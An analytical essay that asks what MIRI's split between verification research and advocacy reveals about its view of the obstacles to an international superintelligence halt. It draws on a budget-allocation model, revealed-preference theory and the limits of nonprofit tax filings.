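# What an organization's split between research and advocacy shows about its strategic beliefs

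## Verification, political will and the organizations that work on them

Several nonprofit organizations want governments to agree on an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans. They divide their money and staff between research and advocacy. Much of the research is on verification, the technical and institutional means by which parties to such an agreement could check that the others comply. Advocacy is work meant to change what the public or policymakers want or do. Outsiders infer an organization's beliefs from this division. In the simplest version, they reason that a group that spends more on persuasion than on verification research must think the obstacle is a lack of political will, meaning that governments and the publics behind them are not ready to adopt a halt and enforce it.

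The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the obvious organization to apply the simple rule to. In a job advertisement, MIRI described its efforts as "largely split between technical governance research and communications", and in an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) projected spending somewhat more on outreach than on research the following year. By the simple rule, MIRI thinks political will is the problem. That may well be true, since MIRI's 2024 communications strategy names persuading the major powers as the objective and as the most viable path. But the strategy states this directly, and it is harder to tell how much of it anyone could have worked out from the split alone.

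People try to infer an organization's beliefs from its split between research and advocacy because they have decisions to make. A donor choosing one organization to fund wants to know how it sees the problem, which the organization may not explain for every project. In a discussion of its fundraiser, MIRI said it wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". A donor who accepts those terms has to rely more on the record of where the money goes. A new group choosing between an engineer and an organizer for its first hire might copy the split of an older group whose judgment it trusts. Critics and well-wishers make these inferences too. When MIRI announced in 2024 that it was moving away from technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), one reader on the Effective Altruism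 Forum explained the decision by saying that if nobody can speed up alignment, somebody has to slow down capabilities. Another admired the humility it must have taken for a famous research group to put policy and communications first.

### What a halt would require

MIRI published a draft treaty for governments, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Governments would ban any training run (the long computation that turns data into a working AI model) that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. They would also ban later rounds of training on an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to a new International Superintelligence Agency before starting them, while smaller runs would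 be unrestricted. The drafters call these numbers guesses. They also want governments to ban or monitor research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, since better methods would let developers train more capable models within the same limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe applications they already have.

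Most of the draft treaty deals with catching violators by tracking AI chips. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The government would also give the agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. The agency would monitor chip factories so that it could track each new chip from fabrication to installation.

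The agency would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same hardware can run a permitted chatbot or train a prohibited model. At declared sites, it could post inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, measure power draw and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work in its own facility to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Suspected hidden sites would be subject to challenge inspections. Each would need approval from a majority of a 15-member council, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

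In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification broadly, as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. They think states could not verify rules about computation in data centers today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Like MIRI's drafters, they focus on chips because chips are physical objects and so much easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

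Verification is difficult because a state must show that its computations obeyed the rules without revealing the computations themselves, which may involve military secrets. One design by Harack and colleagues works roughly as follows. Special hardware in the data center produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short string that identifies the data without revealing it. Later the state feeds the real data into a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. The machines there confirm that the data match the commitments, test them against the rules, and release only the result. Adding new mechanisms to the AI chips themselves would take years, but Harack and colleagues think that engineers could build and install separate devices, for instance in the network equipment, in as little as several months of focused work. These are judgments about designs, and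 they concede that many questions remain open about how hard the network version would be to use at scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

### What political will means

MIRI's researchers distinguish the ability to halt dangerous AI activities from the decision to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that the US national security community and AI governance researchers build this ability, which MIRI calls an "off switch", and prepare for international agreements. Using the off switch would also require political will.

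Political will matters most in the United States and China. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent, and the European Union about 5 percent. If either country stayed out of a halt, much of the computing capacity it was meant to cover would be left out.

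In the United States, the public favors restraining AI much more than the government does. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. After the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reported that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin calculates that the Democrats, who won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives even if their own party were united. The polls covered speed and safety rules, and people who want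 AI to slow down may still object to foreign inspectors in American data centers or to the cost of enforcing a ban abroad.

Some politicians have started to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders complained in April 2026 that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the extinction threat. By September, he and Representative Casar had announced legislation to ban superintelligence, and Alex Sobel had introduced a bill in the British Parliament to do the same. The evidence from China is mostly statements. MIRI keeps a memo, updated in October 2026, of remarks by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and interprets them as showing a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance. That falls well short of a commitment to a halt, and MIRI has an interest in finding such signs.

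### Who works on what

MIRI does both kinds of work. At the time of its 2025 fundraiser, the communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. The governance team studies how a halt could work and helps policymakers with it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from the end of June, lists a representative sample of the output: a new channel called AI StopWatch, with news and commentary seven days a week, and six papers by the Technical Governance Team for a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The two kinds of work overlap, because the governance researchers do much of the talking to officials themselves.

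Campaign groups concentrate on political will. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, puts a "take action" link directly under the extinction warning on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI, his organization, has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. PauseAI organizes street protests. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, the podcast host Shapira (2026) relayed an invitation from PauseAI's British branch to a "March Against AI Extinction" in London on 21 November 2026.

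Academics also work on verification. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* welcomes seven new doctoral students to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's technical governance research. Academic verification work overlaps with MIRI's, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report. That report is also an awkward case for inferring beliefs from output. Harack and colleagues end their summary with a warning that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. But anyone who judged them only by what they produced, well over a hundred pages on how to verify AI agreements, would conclude that they see the technology as the obstacle.

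### Binding constraints, allocations and marginal returns

A restaurant can illustrate the terms allocation, marginal return and binding constraint. Suppose each cook can prepare 20 meals in an evening and each waiter can serve 15. With five cooks and four waiters, the kitchen can make 100 meals but only 60 get served. The owner's allocation is the division of the payroll between cooks and waiters. The marginal return is the gain from the next hire, which is zero meals for a sixth cook and 15 for a fifth waiter. The average so far is 12 served meals per cook, which doesn't show whether hiring another cook would help. The binding constraint is the obstacle whose easing by a given amount would most raise the chance of success, or in this case the number of meals served. Here it is table service, but it can change. With seven waiters, the kitchen becomes the limit and an eighth waiter would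 add nothing.

The restaurant owner in this example employs more cooks than waiters, even though the restaurant is short of waiters. A visitor who judged the owner's main worry by the number of staff in each job would wrongly conclude that it was a shortage of cooks.

A halt needs both verification and political will. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) lists what would help bring about a global pause: mass awareness, the education of politicians, and verification technology ready to enforce a treaty. Verification and will also depend on each other, since governments have good reason not to sign a treaty if they cannot detect cheating, and will not pay for verification equipment if they do not care about a halt. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of agreements that politicians could consider and eventually helped make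 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

People who want AI slowed down disagree about what to fund next. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI argues that policymakers will pass strong enough laws if and only if they come to understand the danger, which would make persuasion the best use of money. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which wrote a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk, disagree. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He instead expects an AI accident with a large death toll, after which Trump would deal with Xi directly, and he said that the United States does not yet have the verification technology to be confident that China had stopped. Both camps can agree that the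 political will is missing today, but they disagree about whether campaigners or a disaster will create it. If a disaster will, it makes sense to spend the time beforehand developing verification tools.

### Three things an observer might learn

That disagreement is about the world, but an allocation can also reflect what an organization values. josefely's friends, for example, mostly know little about AI safety and favor a slowdown for reasons such as lost jobs. A union that shared their concern might put its whole AI budget into lobbying. Nobody could tell from that budget whether the union thought a halt to superintelligence lacked political will or verification, because the union never aimed for a halt.

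An organization's view of its own abilities also affects how it divides its work. MIRI's 2024 strategy rules out investing in protests and grassroots organizing, on the grounds that this work does not suit MIRI's strengths and that others are already making progress with it. The lack of spending therefore does not imply that MIRI considers protests useless, and some of its staff attend them in their own time.

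The simple inference concerns only beliefs about the world, namely whether more political will or better verification would do more for the chance of a halt, whoever brought it about. In practice, an organization's values, its beliefs about the world and its beliefs about its own role are mixed, even in a single decision. The same strategy document explains why MIRI speaks bluntly where other groups hedge. MIRI wants to tell the truth as it sees it, which is at least partly a value. It thinks watered-down messages will not move governments to act, which is a belief about the world. It also sees a gap at the candid end of the debate that it is well placed to fill, which is a belief about itself and its neighbors. MIRI wrote these reasons down, but its communications budget would look the same whichever of them mattered most.

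## How a belief about the binding constraint becomes an allocation

An organization that has decided which obstacle is the binding constraint still has to decide how to divide its money. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik recommends that economists who advise developing countries find the most serious constraint on growth before they look for a remedy. Someone who infers an organization's belief from its budget works backward from the remedy to the diagnosis, which is possible only if different diagnoses lead to different remedies. In a small model of a halt, different diagnoses can lead to the same remedy.

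### Two factors and one budget

Suppose an organization cares only about the chance of a halt and spends its whole budget on verification research and advocacy. Call V the chance that verification will be good enough for governments to rely on, and W the chance that governments will have enough political will. Other people work on both problems, so neither chance would fall to zero if the organization closed. Call these starting chances V0 and W0. The organization spends v million dollars on verification and w million on advocacy. Each million adds a to V or b to W, so a and b measure how productive the organization is at the two activities:

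V = V0 + a·v

W = W0 + b·w

A halt needs both. If the two are independent, like two coin tosses, the chance of getting both is the product:

P = V·W

V0, W0, a and b are the organization's own estimates. V0 and W0 make up its belief about the world, and a and b make up its belief about its own abilities.

The model is crude. In practice, returns would shrink as the organization used up its best opportunities, and neither chance can exceed 1. The two chances are probably not independent either, since governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can check. But these simplifications make it easier to infer the organization's belief, so an observer who can't do so in the model is unlikely to do better with a real budget.

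The best split follows from comparing marginal returns. Extra spending on verification raises P by a·W per million dollars, because better verification only helps if the political will is there too. Extra spending on advocacy raises P by b·V per million, for the same reason in reverse. If b·V is larger, the organization gains by moving money from verification to advocacy. The move raises W and lowers V, which brings the two returns closer together, and the organization should continue until they are equal:

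a·(W0 + b·w) = b·(V0 + a·v)

Dividing both sides by a·b and rearranging gives

w − v = V0/a − W0/b

The term V0/a is the amount the organization would have to spend, at its own rate of progress, to produce the chance of adequate verification that already exists. If V0 is 0.4 and each million dollars the organization spends adds 0.1, that amount is $4 million. W0/b is the corresponding amount for political will. The organization treats both amounts as already spent and divides its budget so that the total for verification, old and new, equals the total for political will.

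Sometimes the budget is too small to make the totals equal. Suppose V0/a is $4 million and W0/b is $2 million, but the organization has only $1 million. To equalize them, it would have to spend $1.5 million on advocacy and minus $0.5 million on verification. Since it cannot spend a negative amount, it puts everything into advocacy. In general, all the money goes to advocacy when V0/a exceeds W0/b by at least the whole budget, and to verification when W0/b exceeds V0/a by at least that much.

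The size of the budget therefore affects the split even if the organization's beliefs never change. With these figures, the organization would spend 100 percent of a $2 million budget on advocacy, 67 percent of a $6 million budget and 60 percent of a $10 million budget. The share would fall because the larger budgets can fund both activities, but an observer might conclude that the organization was losing faith in persuasion.

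An all-or-nothing budget can also come from low productivity. If an organization is very bad at verification research, a is close to zero and V0/a is very large, so it should spend everything on advocacy almost regardless of how good verification is. A group of campaigners with no engineers could be in this position.

### Two opposite beliefs, one budget

Now take an organization with $6 million and consider two beliefs it might hold. The numbers are invented.

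Under belief 1, without the organization's help, verification has a 40 percent chance of being adequate and political will has a 20 percent chance. Each million dollars the organization spends on either one raises its chance by 10 percentage points. Under belief 2, the starting chances are 20 percent for verification and 40 percent for political will, and a million dollars adds only 2 points for verification or 5 points for political will.

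The two beliefs both start from an 8 percent chance of a halt but differ on the binding constraint. Under belief 1, the binding constraint is political will, because ten more points of it would raise the chance to 12 percent, while ten more points of verification would raise it only to 10 percent. Under belief 2, the binding constraint is verification.

Yet the best split is the same under both beliefs. Under belief 1, V0/a is $4 million and W0/b is $2 million. Under belief 2, they are $10 million and $8 million. The difference is $2 million each time, so the organization spends $2 million on verification and $4 million on advocacy.

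| | Belief 1 | Belief 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adequate verification without the organization (V0) | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of adequate political will without it (W0) | 20% | 40% |
| Points that $1 million adds to verification (a) | 10 | 2 |
| Points that $1 million adds to will (b) | 10 | 5 |
| Binding constraint at the start | Political will | Verification |
| Best split of $6 million if P = V·W | $2 million verification, $4 million advocacy | $2 million verification, $4 million advocacy |
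| Chance of a halt, before and after | 8%, 36% | 8%, 14.4% |

An organization with belief 2 spends most of its money on advocacy, which raises the stronger factor, will, even though verification is the bigger problem. Because P is a product, raising either factor by a tenth raises P by a tenth, so a dollar raises P most when it goes to the factor it can increase by the larger proportion. Under belief 2, the first million would raise verification from 20 to 22 percent, an increase of a tenth, or will from 40 to 45 percent, an increase of an eighth, so it is better spent on advocacy.

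An observer who applies the simple rule would conclude that the organization thinks political will is the obstacle. That conclusion is correct under belief 1 and wrong under belief 2.

Acting on this mistake could lower the chance of a halt. Suppose belief 2 is right, and a new group also has $6 million but can add 10 points per million to either factor. Its best split is $4 million for verification and $2 million for advocacy, which gives a 36 percent chance of a halt. If it copies the older organization's split instead, the chance is 32 percent. That split was a good choice for the older organization because it was bad at verification research, which isn't true of the new group.

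### When one factor cannot make up for the other

In the product model, more political will can compensate for poor verification. A 60 percent chance of will and a 20 percent chance of verification are as good as 30 and 40 percent. Some obstacles don't work like that. In a restaurant with too few waiters, another cook adds no served meals at all. The corresponding formula for a halt is

P = min(V, W)

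which means that the chance of success equals the smaller of the two. This would be correct if the two chances overlapped completely, so that whenever the scarcer condition held, the other held as well. Extra spending on the stronger factor would then be wasted.

The best strategy is now to spend on the weaker factor until it catches up, then keep the two level. An organization with belief 1 spends its first $2 million on advocacy, which raises will from 20 to 40 percent. It then divides the remaining $4 million equally between verification and advocacy. The totals are again $2 million for verification and $4 million for advocacy, and the chance of a halt rises from 20 to 60 percent.

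Under belief 2, verification is at 20 percent and will is at 40 percent. Raising verification to 40 percent would take $10 million. The organization has $6 million, so it spends all of it on verification, which rises to 32 percent. The two beliefs led to identical budgets in the product model, but here they lead to very different ones, and the simple rule gives the right answer for both.

We can infer what an organization believes the binding constraint is from its spending when one factor cannot make up for the other and the organization can strengthen the weaker one. The second condition matters because if the organization with belief 2 could do nothing for verification, the chance of a halt would stay at 20 percent however it spent its money. It would have no reason to prefer one split to another, so its budget would not show what it thought the obstacle was. If either condition fails,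 the split reflects a mix of the organization's beliefs about the world and about its own abilities.

Even when both conditions hold, the gap between the factors has to be large compared with the budget. Suppose verification starts at 30 percent and will starts at 32 percent, and a million dollars adds 10 points to verification but only 2 points to will. The organization can close the gap by spending $0.2 million on verification. After that, it must spend five times as much on advocacy as on verification to keep the two level, because each point of will costs five times as much. It therefore spends about $4.8 million of its $6 million budget on advocacy, although verification was the weaker factor at the start.

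A real halt probably lies somewhere between the two formulas, because political will can replace some verification. Governments willing to have chips switched off whenever monitoring fell short, as in MIRI's draft treaty, could use cruder tools to check what the chips compute. But they would still need to find the chips. However strong their will, they couldn't punish violations they had no way to detect, so at some point they would need better verification.

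### The identification problem

The product model has an identification problem, meaning that several different beliefs would produce the same observed behavior. The observer sees one difference, w − v, but wants to know four quantities, V0, W0, a and b, and infinitely many combinations of them give a difference of $2 million. The observer does learn that the organization considers the existing chance of verification equivalent to $2 million more of its own work than the existing chance of will, but that is of little use to a donor who wants to know which obstacle the organization considers worse.

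Belief 1 leads to the same split as Belief 2 at budgets of $1 million, $6 million and $10 million. An observer therefore could not tell which belief the organization held from more precise accounts, or from more years of accounts if only the size of the budget changed.

If the organization spends everything on advocacy, the observer learns even less, because the split then gives only a lower limit on the difference between V0/a and W0/b. With a $6 million budget, V0/a must exceed W0/b by at least $6 million, but the difference could be $7 million or $700 million.

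Economists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1930s, mostly over what purchases show about people's preferences. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that the theory of consumer demand had become empty by the time he started out. Economists claimed that people act to maximize their utility, or satisfaction. When challenged to say what utility was, they replied that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them most. Samuelson reduced this, with only a little exaggeration, to the statement that people do what they do. He wanted a prediction about prices and quantities that could turn out to be false.

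His solution requires two observations of the same shopper. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and the shopper buys two apples and four pears for $10. Four apples and two pears would have cost $8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four apples and two pears for $10, when Monday's basket would have cost $8. Each day the shopper turned down a cheaper basket that they chose on the other day. Nobody with a fixed ranking of the two baskets would do that. The rule against such reversals is a form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger version for longer chains of choices. When choices obey both, economists can construct a ranking that fits them. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), a philosophical critique, Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to build such a ranking from a limited set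 of observed choices.

Samuelson's method needs both prices and quantities. The relevant price here is what the organization pays for an extra percentage point of verification or will. Under belief 1, both cost $100,000 a point. Under belief 2, a point of verification costs $500,000 and a point of will costs $200,000. A published budget shows only the total spent on each activity, without these prices or the number of points bought. It is like a bank statement that shows a shopper spent $4 at one stall and $2 at another, but not the prices or the number of apples.

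### Choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

Shoppers can also be mistaken about what they are buying. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that people have all the relevant information about their options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to treating this special case as the general one. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that preferences, as economists actually use the term, are states of mind that determine choices only together with beliefs.

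His later chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the point with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, but she is alive and he could have eloped with her. If his choice defined his preference, he would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. He chose death because he falsely believed that eloping was no longer possible.

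In another example from the chapter, the price of private prison shares rose sharply after Donald Trump defeated Hillary Clinton, who had proposed shutting the prisons down. Investors had wanted higher returns all along, so to explain why they suddenly bought these shares, an economist has to mention what they believed about the election's consequences.

Hausman is concerned with people who infer preferences and forget about beliefs. Someone who studies MIRI's budget to learn its strategy does the reverse. MIRI openly wants a halt, so the observer takes that preference for granted and tries to infer its strategic beliefs. Similarly, someone who knows that Romeo would rather elope than die can infer from the poison that he thinks Juliet is dead. That inference works because only one plausible belief would explain what he did. But the organization's $4 million for advocacy has at least two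 explanations, even for an observer who knows exactly what it wants.

Abilities add a further complication. In *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman argues that Hausman's two factors, preference and belief, are necessary for a choice but not sufficient, so choices would not reveal preferences even if the beliefs were known. The model can accommodate some of this by treating a and b as beliefs about ability, but an observer then has to separate two kinds of belief from each other and from preference.

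A donor who only wants to predict an organization's behavior may still need to know what it believes. Beck argues that predictions about new situations can depend on getting people's beliefs right. In his example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam does next. Beck is answering philosophers who hold that a preference in economics is simply a pattern in someone's choices, and that economists need not speculate about the state of mind behind it.

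The same thing can happen with the $6 million budget. Suppose outside researchers make a breakthrough that adds 10 points to the chance of adequate verification. An organization with belief 1 would cut its verification spending from $2 million to $1.5 million. An organization with belief 2 would stop spending on verification, because the breakthrough is worth $5 million of its own slow work. A donor who had given money for verification research would want to know in advance which response to expect, but could not have learned this from the earlier budgets, which were identical under both beliefs.

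### Manski's ultimatum game

The economist Charles Manski illustrates the identification problem in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) with the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment. One player, the proposer, receives money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that many people care about fairness.

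Manski imagines some proposers who want as much money as possible for themselves and others who care equally about both players' payoffs. Proposers also have different expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the offer. The table shows the best offer from a sum of $12 for each of the six combinations of goal and expectation.

| What the proposer expects | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair-minded |
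|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half the money | $3 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half the money | $6 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for all the money | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, which is $6. Two of those four are selfish and offer that much because they fear that the responder will refuse less. An experimenter who sees a $6 offer therefore cannot tell whether the proposer is fair-minded or selfish and worried about refusal. Among these six types, an offer of $3 or $8 would reveal the proposer's motive, but experimenters often see the even split.

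Like the $6 offer, the split of $2 million and $4 million is a sensible compromise that organizations with quite different beliefs could reach.

Economists often deal with this difficulty by assuming that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true probabilities, so that researchers only have to discover their preferences. Manski finds this assumption implausible in many cases, such as the decision to go to college. Economists who study how a degree affects earnings disagree about the answer, so teenagers probably don't know it either. He also showed that a wrong assumption about expectations can lead to a false conclusion about preferences. If teenagers ignore their own ability when they estimate how college will affect their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

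It would be just as risky to assume that an organization sees the world as informed outsiders do, since even people who want AI slowed down disagree about what would create political will. An observer who assumes the organization shares their expectations may attribute an unfamiliar budget to incompetence or bad faith, when the organization just has a different estimate of W0 or b.

### What extra assumptions and data can do

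Identification problems are sometimes solvable. Hausman accepts that economists routinely infer preferences from behavior by adding assumptions about what people believe. He criticizes those who think choices alone are enough.

In the model, one extra assumption rescues the simple rule. If the organization is equally productive at both activities, so that a = b, the formula becomes

w − v = (V0 − W0)/a

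and the organization spends more on advocacy exactly when it thinks political will is the weaker factor. This is true for P = min(V, W) as well. People who apply the simple rule may not realize it, but they are in effect assuming that an organization can improve verification and political will equally well with the same money.

A weaker assumption can be enough. In the product model, suppose an observer knows that the organization considers itself at least as productive at verification research as at advocacy. If it still spends more on advocacy, it must think that will is the weaker factor, since it has no other reason to favor advocacy. This inference can fail if P = min(V, W), because the organization may be spending more on advocacy only because will is more expensive to raise, as in the example with the five-to-one ratio. The observer would then need to know that the organization is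 at least as productive at advocacy as at verification research. The assumption that supports the inference under one formula can therefore undermine it under the other, so the observer has to know whether will can make up for verification.

Manski prefers to collect more data. He advises asking people for their expectations as numerical probabilities and combining the answers with data on what they do. Many economists used to resist this because they thought one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the scientific basis of that attitude and found little. The resistance came partly from disappointing results in the 1950s and early 1960s, when researchers tried to predict purchases from verbal answers about household finances.

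Surveys have worked better when they ask for numerical probabilities. In the 1960s, F. Thomas Juster asked consumers for the probability that they would buy a car or a household appliance, and their answers predicted purchases better than yes-or-no answers about their intentions. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked for the probabilities of events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. According to Manski, respondents are as willing to answer these questions as the traditional verbal ones. They use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5. Verbal answers are harder to compare, because one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely".

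An organization could give figures for V0 and W0 in the same way, estimating how likely each condition would be if it did nothing, and the observer would not have to infer its view of the binding constraint. A statement that persuasion is the best use of its money would not settle the question, because an organization with belief 2 could honestly say the same. Its leaders might shade their answers for donors or allies, which is one reason to compare the figures with the budget. If they gave the starting chances of belief 2 and claimed to be equally good at both activities, then under the product model they would spend more on verification than on advocacy. If they spent more on advocacy, either at least one of their answers would be wrong or they would want something besides a halt.

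## Counting effort in budgets, staff and publications

The two-factor model assumes that an observer can see how much an organization spends on verification research and on advocacy. But someone at the organization has to decide what counts as research, and another accountant could reach a different total from the same receipts.

### MIRI's budget for 2026

In a footnote to its 2025 appeal, MIRI broke down its median projection for 2026 of about $8 million.

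| | People | Programs and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |
| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Research | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million |

MIRI described this as a roughly even three-way split. An observer comparing research with advocacy will probably leave out operations, since they support both. Outreach then makes up $3.2 million of $5.5 million, or 58 percent. But it makes up only $2 million of the $4.1 million MIRI expected to spend on pay for research and outreach, or 49 percent. The percentages differ because program costs are six times as high for outreach as for research.

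In the model, w − v is $0.9 million if the observer counts all spending and minus $0.1 million if the observer counts only pay. Taken literally, the simple rule implies that MIRI considers political will the obstacle in the first case and verification the obstacle in the second. A difference of $0.1 million in a rough projection means very little, so it is fairer to call the payroll even. The observer still has to choose between an even split and a clear tilt toward outreach. Payroll may be the better guide to what MIRI means to do for several years, because ending a project is easier than dismissing a team. Total spending is a better guide to what MIRI planned to do in 2026.

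Budget labels can also make the split hard to measure. MIRI books communications under outreach and most governance work under research, but it includes an unstated amount of governance work in outreach. If that amount were $450,000, moving it to research would make the two lines equal. Whether it belongs in research depends on how the governance researchers spent it. If they spent it on briefing officials, it was advocacy, and MIRI was right to book it under outreach.

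The outreach line probably omits some advocacy. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, its president, Nate Soares, and the governance researchers have done most of its talking to policymakers and national security professionals. Most of the researchers' pay, including pay for time in those meetings, presumably counts as research. If Bourgon's salary counts as operations, the 58 percent excludes his meetings. The research line also covers work other than verification. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment work, and its governance team also wants to work out which laws would require tamper-proof monitoring of chips.

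Finally, these figures are plans. They include $0.6 million to $1 million for staff MIRI had not yet hired, and MIRI did not know whether the communications team would gain one or two people or many more. It was seeking $6 million at the time, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It later reported that it had raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching funds. Because of this shortfall, MIRI's actual spending may have differed from the projection.

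### What tax filings record

An observer who wants figures from outside a fundraising appeal can use Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Most US charities must file it every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and show it to anyone who asks. It covers revenue, the pay of officers and top employees, program accomplishments and "functional expenses", where the charity divides each cost among programs, administration and fundraising.

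That division may not separate research from public advocacy, because both can count as programs. A charity that moved $1 million from verification papers to television advertisements could report the same three totals as before. The section on accomplishments may describe the two activities separately, but the charity decides how to group its work.

The form also excludes donated services from expenses, although ordinary financial statements usually include them, according to *Cost Allocation on the IRS Form 990* by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs. A protest group whose stewards and designers work for free therefore looks smaller beside a research institute that pays its staff. Michelle Yetman, an accounting professor at the University of California, Davis, told Byrne in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management* (2024) that the IRS takes a long time to process the forms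 and doesn't audit them, since no tax is due.

US charities with 501(c)(3) status, which can receive tax-deductible gifts and may lobby only within legal limits, report their lobbying on a separate attachment, Schedule C. The charity and the IRS must both make the schedule public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*.

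Lobbying in this sense is much narrower than advocacy. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) define lobbying for charities that have chosen to have it judged by how much they spend on it. Suppose such a charity wants a ban on superintelligence. Asking a senator's aide to support a particular bill is direct lobbying. Backing the bill on its website and telling readers to call their senators is grassroots lobbying. Praising the bill there without encouraging anyone to act generally doesn't count as lobbying. The same goes for a page that warns of extinction without mentioning legislation, and for a meeting to persuade the White House to issue an executive order.

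The IRS also exempts nonpartisan research, which may take a side as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinions. A charity that answers a legislative committee's written request for technical advice isn't lobbying either. In late 2025, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify. A similar written invitation from Congress, if it asked for technical advice, could lead to hours of contact with legislators and no entry on Schedule C. The schedule therefore gives at best a minimum for advocacy, since a charity could spend its whole budget on changing minds about AI and truthfully report no lobbying.

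### Joint costs and misreported expenses

Some advocacy is counted as fundraising. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI warned readers that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and asked them for money. The accounting firm KLR gives the more routine example, in *Form 990 Statement of Functional Expenses*, of a monthly or quarterly newsletter that contains both educational material and a request for donations.

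Accountants call the cost of such a newsletter a joint cost. *Nonprofits must allocate joint costs*, from the firm 415 Group, explains that US accounting standards require nonprofits to divide it between programs and fundraising. A charity that books any part of it as a program expense must disclose the joint cost to the IRS, a rule that already appeared in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (1992). If the newsletter costs $100,000 and the accountant assigns 60 percent to education, the charity reports $60,000 under programs and $40,000 under fundraising. An observer who counted only program expenses would miss that $40,000, even though it helped deliver the same warning about AI.

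Charities often report their fundraising costs incorrectly. Researchers at Indiana University and the Urban Institute found that 37 percent of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000 reported no costs for fundraising or special events, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. Among those that raised $5 million or more, over 18 percent reported none. The researchers found this implausible because raising money almost always costs money.

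Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, investigated these zeros. Michelle Yetman told Byrne that they searched the nonprofits' websites for signs of fundraising and, where they could, compared Form 990 with the audited accounts. The accounts often showed fundraising expenses when the form showed none. The researchers also estimated how much each nonprofit's managers stood to gain, in donations and pay, from reporting a high share of spending on programs. Misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain and less common where an outside accountant was involved.

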